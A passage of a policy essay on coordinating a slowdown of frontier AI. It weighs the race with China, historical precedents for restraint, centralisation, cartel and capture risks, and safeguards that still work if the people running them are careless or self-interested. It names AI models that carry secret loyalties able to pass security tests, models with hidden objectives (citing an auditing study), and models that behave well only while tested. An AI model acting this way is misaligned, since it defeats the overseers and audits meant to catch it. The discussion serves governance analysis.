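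In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the entrepreneur calls the idea that China would keep going if America slowed down "complete BS". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea's influence in Washington to three beliefs that spread after the release of ChatGPT, namely that human-level AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Someone who doubts the last two beliefs has less reason to think that each month of delay matters.

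None of this shows that China would restrain itself. The two governments have agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a limit. Sacks himself said in May that they might find common ground (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). Grace argued in her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting a slowdown, China could propose a joint one and expect the United States to accept. We would learn more from a serious offer by either government, with inspections attached, than from either side's predictions about the other.

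### If we don't build it, someone else will

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is a careful version of the claim that technology is inevitable. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Others conclude that if one developer abstains from building a dangerous system, another will build it.

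Grace replies that people choose which technologies to pursue, and often hold back valuable ones. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a medicine until 1939. Grace thinks people who worry about AI tend to treat any economic pressure as irresistible, when real pressures are finite and fairly small obstacles can hold them back for years.

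Most of Grace's examples are of delay rather than permanent refusal. Penicillin arrived and the vaccine trials resumed, so both cases fit Bostrom's conjecture, but they also show that a technology that arrives eventually can be delayed. Grace argues that even a couple of years' delay could be valuable, because research would continue, governments would change and the public might be persuaded. But AI has far more funding than penicillin had in 1930, so the same small obstacles might not delay it for as long.

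Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument is harder to answer. He argues that the number of developers able to build dangerous AI will keep growing. Grace quotes him as saying that AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the problem unless progress in chips and software also stopped.

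A Chinese model released in July 2026 supports his argument. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models and cost roughly 40% less. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights ten days later, which would let anyone with enough chips run and modify it.

How long a small group of developers can hold the line depends on how quickly costs fall. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer with 1% of the leaders' computing power can match their present model after:

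ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

If the requirement falls threefold a year, it takes 4.2 years. This assumes that the smaller developer learns about every improvement. It would take longer if the leaders stopped publishing their methods or stopped looking for better ones.

An agreement among about nine companies might therefore hold for several years, but probably not for several decades without limits on chips and research. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a plan to keep a small group in charge of AI forever, but weak against one to gain two years for alignment research. It would become stronger if developers with little computing power began to match the most advanced models within months, because an agreement would then be unlikely to gain even two years.

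### Slow governments

A rule on AI might be out of date by the time it takes effect. In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. In the four years before the essay, AI systems went from barely able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading developers. Congress can take several years to pass a single law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026.

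Governments can move faster when they don't need a new law. American officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline three days after its release, and the White House Accord came 17 days after the chief executives' September statements. But this speed meant giving up good procedure in the first case, which was secretive, and legal force in the second, which is voluntary.

Amodei thinks there is now an opportunity to act, because the risks are obvious and voters dislike unregulated AI. In September the Senate refused to pass mandatory safety reviews, which suggests that the opportunity is more limited than he hoped. A federal law in 2027 would be good evidence for his view, while another year of failed bills would support his comparison with Treebeard.

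Grace adds that a government needn't understand AI perfectly to slow it down, since badly informed rules slow many industries by accident. Such rules can cause delay, but they might also slow safety research or miss the most dangerous work. Governments are too slow only relative to AI, so even a modest voluntary slowdown would give them more time to catch up.

### What happened after 12 September

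Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. On Saturday, 12 September 2026, all four executives in her later post endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, which tested part of that guess.

In Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. An interview released that day revealed that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because Altman thought it could do its safety work better as a private company. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was right, though the details needed work.

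Late that night Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down. The easiest way for them to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, was to agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he told them to stop asking for an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", or for an approval system that would replace liability for harm. If they didn't slow down without these, he would conclude that they had wanted favourable regulation all along.

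Sacks had a point, because companies can take some steps without anyone's permission. Altman accepted this when he said, according to ABC News, that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. But his reply doesn't address the fear of being overtaken, which is the main reason for slowing down together. An agreement to slow down is also the kind that competition law is most likely to forbid.

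By early December, words and actions had diverged:

| | In September | By early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a slower pace and promised to admit outside evaluators | Admitted them, adopted a 14-day wait before new models work on their successors, and postponed its next training run from November to January; also released Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised evaluators similar access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; admitted evaluators on narrower terms; had a stronger unreleased model by November |
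| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Signed the White House Accord, which sets no speed limit |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's essay | Signed the same accord |
| White House | Trump dismissed the danger, then sponsored the accord and agreed to a dialogue with China | Set deadlines for internal safety teams and outside auditors |
| Chinese developers | Made no similar declaration | Faced tighter American limits on renting chips, which may slow them whether they like it or not |

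Two days after the endorsements, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026), so his decision to sponsor an accord later that month was a real change. But the accord calls for companies to check their models, not to build them more slowly.

Among the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI did the most. Ortutay reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted his delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. He could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The 14-day wait could also grow longer, The Straits Times reports.

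The companies did change their behaviour, but only slightly, and each acted alone. Neither company's delay depended on what the other did, and no company promised to slow down if the rest did. The executives had shown that they could agree in public within a day, but not that they could agree on a limit, which is the step Grace wanted her readers to examine.

Measured AI progress shows no sign of slowing yet. Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR's autumn study of Anthropic also pointed to an acceleration. Model releases also continued, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), eight weeks after Amodei's first essay.

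These figures do not rule out an effect from the September statements. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, and Anthropic's postponement began only in November, so any effect on capabilities would mostly appear in 2027. OpenAI's September pause might already have had a small effect, but nobody outside the company can tell how much faster it would have progressed without the pause.

### Technologies that people held back

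Earlier cases of restraint can help in judging whether people could hold back AI. The most useful things to know about each case are how much people gave up and how easily others could see a breach.

In July 1974, leading American biologists called for a pause on combining DNA from different organisms. The pause ended the following February at the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under precautions. They had given up several months of research, when almost nobody was yet selling products based on it. Scientists wanted to publish their results and most of them needed public grants, so a secret experiment brought little reward. But competition soon tested the rules that followed. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team in San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, had used a piece of bacterial DNA before officials had certified it.

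Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of human babies, and no verified case has followed. Little money was at stake, because few people want a cloned child and the method is dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A clinic could hide its work for a while, but anyone who wanted credit for a cloned baby would have to allow a DNA test.

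Germline editing changes the genes that a person passes on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace considers human genetic modification a striking example of restraint, because countries have barely pursued it even though it might make them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement. But any competitive gain would take about twenty years, until the edited children grew up. Parents can also avoid many inherited diseases already by screening embryos. He Jiankui's case shows that a small team can hide a breach until it is too late to undo.

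The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most impressive of the four. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. CFCs were valuable, but manufacturers were developing substitutes they could expect to profit from. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones to comply. Every country eventually joined.

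Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air, wherever they came from. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The ozone layer could withstand the roughly six years that detection took.

| | What people gave up | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|
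| Gene-splicing pause, 1974–75 | Months of research | Publications, grants and colleagues |
| Human cloning | Very little | A DNA test, once someone claims success |
| Germline editing | Some medical benefits, mostly far off | Often only after a birth |
| CFCs | A profitable product with substitutes on the way | Measurements of the air, sometimes years late |
| Frontier AI | Possibly enormous wealth and military power, soon | Large data centres are visible; research and small sites are much harder to find |

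AI is a harder case than any of the others because it is both very tempting to build and very hard to detect. Success with CFCs therefore doesn't show that a ban on advanced AI would work, though it does suggest ways to improve the odds. Grace thinks that specialised AI, for instance in medicine, could deliver many of the benefits people hope to get from more general systems. If so, it might serve as a substitute, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs. She also argues that the temptation is partly a mistake, since nobody gains from building a machine that kills everyone. This argument would help only if the people in charge agreed about the danger.

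The Montreal Protocol is also a precedent for starting with partial measures. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later, with better evidence and better substitutes, they agreed to phase them out.

### Halting and slowing

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build it first, it has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about whether a halt is possible, while the other two are reasons not to want one. Someone who thinks the technical problem is much harder than Amodei does could reject those two.

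He does support slowing down, though he thinks it would have made little sense in 2023. Models then were too simple to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now worth having.

The arguments for infeasibility apply very differently to a complete halt, to a delay of several months, and to measures such as outside evaluation and shared tests:

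| Argument | Complete halt | Delay of several months | Evaluators and shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will go ahead | Strong unless China halts too | Strong only if the delay approaches the length of the lead | Weak, because they cost little time |
| Too much money | Strong | Weak for weeks, untested for months | Weak |
| Investors would replace the executives | Plausible | Untested | Weak |
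| The technology will come anyway | A reason to expect the halt to end | Weak, because the aim is only to gain time | Irrelevant |
| Too many developers | Stronger every year | Weak at first | A problem if important developers stay out |
| Governments are too slow | Strong, because a halt needs a treaty | Moderate, because companies can begin alone | Weak, because companies have begun |

ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements with China similarly. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, but he argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties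 that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

The most feasible measures may be too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He thinks the driver should stop. Häggström supposes there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, less than a quarter of the shortest delay that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

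Mowshowitz is also sceptical of Anthropic's approach of staying near the front and setting an example for others to copy. Amodei says that when recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this, but points out that a company at the front also draws others into racing towards superintelligence.

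The arguments for infeasibility are strongest against a permanent halt by the United States alone, which hardly anyone proposes. They are much weaker against a joint slowdown of a year or two, though that would still require an agreement on limits that neither the companies nor the two governments have reached. Anthropic has said it will review its own delay in January. If it extends the delay while its rivals carry on, investors and competitors will have to respond to a slowdown that puts the company at some disadvantage.

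## Could coordination make things worse?

Even if developers and governments arrange a slowdown, it could leave the world in more danger. Any arrangement strong enough to stop a reckless developer gives a person or committee the power to decide for all developers, and whoever holds that power may be reckless, mistaken or corrupt. The outcome could then depend more on luck, because no competitor would remain to expose or resist a bad decision.

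### One project or several

The most centralised kind of coordination would merge the West's leading AI projects into one. The following figures are invented. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of having a reckless leader, who will cause a catastrophe unless a rival project prevents it. A single project has no rivals, so the risk is 10%. With five projects, there is a 41% chance that at least one leader is reckless, but the other projects may contain the damage. If they contain each reckless project with probability c, the chance of a catastrophe is:

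1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − c))^5

| | Average risk | Risk if one particular leader is careful | Risk if that leader is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Five projects, rivals contain half of reckless ones | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| Five projects, rivals contain nine in ten | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Five projects are safer than one only if rivals contain more than about 79% of the reckless projects. If rivals contain half, five projects are more than twice as dangerous as one, even though the outcome depends less on any particular leader.

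How well rival developers could contain a catastrophe depends on its kind. They could do little to stop an engineered virus once it was spreading, which is a reason to have fewer projects. They could do much more to stop a developer trying to seize power, since they would have comparable AI to detect and resist the attempt.

These figures leave out racing. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that regulation could also restrain that race, and that competitors sometimes improve safety by inspecting one another's systems. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead over China and leave time to slow down later, or it might provoke China to pool its own. Thieves would also have fewer projects to break into, but a single project would be a more tempting target.

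Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising AI development is probably harmful because it concentrates power. As a compromise, a single project could build the models and many companies could adapt and sell them. But that competition would depend on rules, which a government can cancel more easily than it can get rid of real competitors.

### Coups with fewer people

Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs many others to help. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

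- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might pass security tests and take effect after an army had adopted them.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

A single joint project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely. Fewer outside experts could examine its models, and no competitor would push it to sell the best ones. Keeping several projects would not remove the danger, because one might pull far ahead of the others, and a president could give orders to all of them.

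Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing the most capable systems among several institutions, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, failed. A developer seriously trying to hide a loyalty would be harder to catch, and would presumably refuse auditors that access.

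Another safeguard is to give several states a say. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a project run by a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, under an interim agreement that a permanent one would later replace. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, is a partial precedent. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have supervised it since the 1970s under a treaty that requires all three to agree on major questions. The arrangement has lasted, but it did not stop Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs that he later used in Pakistan's bomb programme.

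Expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress put one on a surveillance power in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed the power several times. It did not end the bulk collection of phone records under that power until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the collection. An expiry date gives opponents a chance to end a power, but they need to know how it is being used. An expiry date would also do little to stop a project that had become powerful enough to ignore it.

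### Who watches Plan A?

The critic who called Plan A only half a deal also objects to the surveillance it would make possible. Under the plan, the United States and China would slow AI down together and inspect each other's data centres. Governments would have physical access to almost all AI computing, at a time when people might use AI for nearly everything. The plan allows some private use, in which companies keep no record of conversations, but caps the computing power available for it. According to the critic, the caps are equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips with full privacy, 100 million with partial privacy and 100 billion with none. If the world used all of that computing power, about 0.1% of it would have full or partial privacy.

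The plan would also ban new advanced models with published weights, so people could not avoid the inspectors by running one themselves. The critic notes that Plan A has an elaborate threat to keep countries in the deal, but nothing similar to make them respect privacy.

A further objection is that either government could use its power to destroy the other's data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, a government might do so in a trade war if its economy depended less on chips than the other's.

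Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome better rules for settling disputes, but that even without them the deal would be better than the present course. More companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see how they trained it, which should make abuses of power harder. He says the plan would still work acceptably if it allowed published weights and much more private use. Published weights might eventually help terrorists engineer a pandemic, so allowing them would make the world depend more on its defences against disease.

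Kokotajlo is probably right that secret development by a few companies concentrates power more than Plan A would. But the two governments could start with Plan A and later drop the privacy and the openness while keeping the inspections. He accepts this risk and answers that other plans have the same weakness. A treaty could at least tie the inspections to the openness, so that a government that stopped publishing lost its right to inspect. Nobody has tried this, and two governments that wanted more control could agree to ignore the rule.

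### Safety as an excuse for a cartel

A joint slowdown could be profitable. Suppose four developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with one another. If all four cut this by a quarter, each saves $10 billion a year, and customers have no better product to switch to. The same cut could also reduce the risk, so outsiders cannot tell from the companies' willingness to slow down whether they are motivated by safety or profit.

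Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued within a week of the chief executives' statements of 12 September. They argue that the companies agreed to give customers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their evidence includes the September statements and the July statement by employees. Their case is weakest on the alleged agreement, since none of the executives accepted a limit.

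A firm agreement to pause would be easier to challenge legally than a loose one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement.

That is why companies want an antitrust exemption, and why others distrust them. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questions the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and for permission to limit development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the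 Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

This suspicion has good precedents. In 1980, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association to keep a plastic rival out of its safety code, and won by 394 votes to 390. A plastics company sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel side immunity. A private lawsuit exposed that scheme, and a broad exemption would prevent such lawsuits.

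Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as official letters on whether the government would challenge a particular agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. Guidance is easier to correct than a law, but it would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits.

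*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests modelling a narrower exemption on the American one for sharing information about cyberattacks. That exemption has an expiry date. It lapsed in October 2025 during a government shutdown, and Congress did not revive it until November. If a pause on AI depended on a similar exemption, an unrelated budget dispute could end the pause.

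A law requiring every developer to stop at a stated point would avoid most of this, as Felstead argues, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Such a law would also take the choice of stopping point away from the companies that profit from it.

### Capture by the companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but argues that Amodei should not set the pace because his proposals all benefit Anthropic and he can revise them when they become inconvenient. For example, a law requiring the tests and audits that Anthropic has already adopted would cost its rivals more than it would cost Anthropic.

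Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic engineers at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply to work at Anthropic. He contrasts bank supervisors, who have legal authority, with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

An idea isn't bad just because it benefits Anthropic. Karpf's examples also suggest a slightly different remedy from his. The law required Enron to have an outside audit, but Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Legal power also isn't enough if officials hesitate to use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

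Anthropic's own proposal includes some protection against biased evaluations. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal would require evaluators without financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

The evidence for assigning auditors is unusually good. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The effect might be smaller for AI,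 because an evaluator's judgement is much harder to recheck than a pollution reading.

Separating the people who assess a danger from those who want the project to go ahead also seems to help. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator. Japan then set up an independent regulator, which in 2024 refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it might sit on an active fault.

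Published reasons and rights of appeal make favouritism easier to challenge, but appeals can take many years. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel did not finally defeat the fine until 2024. An AI developer that waited 15 years for a ruling would have lost its market long before the ruling came.

### When the careless catch up

Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", as Felstead reports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. The careless one has a 10% chance of getting to transformative AI first. The total risk is:

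0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%

Now suppose the careful developer slows down and uses the time to cut its own risk to 2%, but the careless developer's chance of being first doubles to 20%. The total risk rises to 9.6%. The slowdown lowers the total risk only if the careless developer's chance of being first stays below about 17%.

An agreement could therefore let its members speed up again if an outsider came too close. The 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States had a similar clause. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons unless a country outside the treaty built larger ones. Japan stayed out and refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The clause kept them from falling behind, but it also meant that one secretive outsider could loosen the limit for everyone.

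### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause on training large models does not necessarily stop factories from making chips. Suppose that each year the stock of AI chips doubles and, as in the estimate used earlier, developers get six times as much out of each chip. After a one-year pause, they could train a model with 12 times the effective computing power of the last one, and after two years with 144 times. Without the pause, they would have reached the same level through a series of intermediate models, with a chance to find problems in each. If research on efficiency stopped too, the jumps would be only twofold and fourfold.

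Competition might also intensify during the pause. Barak (2026) warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that companies still free to sell existing models could fight harder for customers before the "thaw". Governments might push research as close as possible to what they had agreed not to do.

Under the naval treaties, the leading naval powers almost stopped building battleships from 1922. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and Britain began work on two battleships the next day. But British shipyards and gun factories had shrunk during the break, which slowed rearmament. If a pause covered only AI training, chip factories would keep growing, so AI developers would probably not face a similar delay when it ended.

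The remedy is to limit new chips as well, or to raise the ceiling in steps afterwards. If each new model could use at most three times the effective computing power of the last, developers would need three steps to reach a 12-fold increase. Nobody has tested this, and the pressure to skip steps would be greatest just after the pause, when every company had idle chips.

### Narrow restrictions and more competition

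Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, favours keeping several competing developers and restricting only specific, measurable risks. He fears measures that reserve the best AI for a privileged few. Barak argues that a pause could entrench today's leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had already tested a bomb. He thinks the treaty's bargain is easier to justify than a similar one for AI, because AI has far more peaceful uses than nuclear technology.

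Barak sketches how coordination could go wrong. After a terrorist attack using AI, the US government panics and bars the public from all new models. Companies keep using them for research, and the government uses them for national security. Rumours about their power alarm China, which starts its own secret project, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes. Barak thinks that if a model is safe enough to help build its successor, its developer should be able to make it safe enough to sell.

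He thinks a verified pause should be among the options, and he was pleasantly surprised by how much Plan A would spread power.

His approach works if dangers show up in measurements before they become catastrophic. He believes they probably will, because today's models misbehave in ways related to their assigned task and do not seem to conspire. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description, but it also shows that measurable signs may not be enough, since OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the early ones. If a model learnt to behave well during tests, a rule that applied only once a risk had been measured would come too late.

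### What still works in bad hands

The table shows what would happen to various measures if the people running them were incompetent or mainly served themselves.

| Measure | Run by incompetent people | Run by self-interested people |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders can notice mistakes | Companies may hide things, but staff can expose them |
| Several evaluators, whom the developer neither chooses nor pays | One may catch what another misses | Harder to corrupt than a single evaluator |
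| A fixed wait before a new model works on its successors | Still gives time, though people may waste it | Still works if outsiders can check the dates |
| A halt that lapses unless a second body confirms it | A mistaken halt lasts only weeks | The same, unless both bodies collude |
| A private pact among developers | May set the wrong limit | May become a cartel |
| One agency that licenses every model | Its mistakes affect everyone | Can favour friends and block rivals |
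| One joint project | No rival can correct it | Could help someone seize power |

The measures in the upper half of the table keep much of their benefit because they add information or time without making everyone depend on one person's judgement. Most are also weak. Publishing a bad test result does not stop a dangerous model, and a 14-day wait ends whatever people have learnt.

Stopping a dangerous model requires someone with the legal power to block it. If several officials had that power, and any of them could order a short halt, it would matter less if one were lazy or under the developer's influence. If each of three officials independently ignored a danger half the time, all three would ignore it only 12.5% of the time. Three officials would also order more unnecessary halts than one. If the same president could dismiss all three, their decisions would not be independent, and the chance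 that all of them ignored the danger could be close to 50%.
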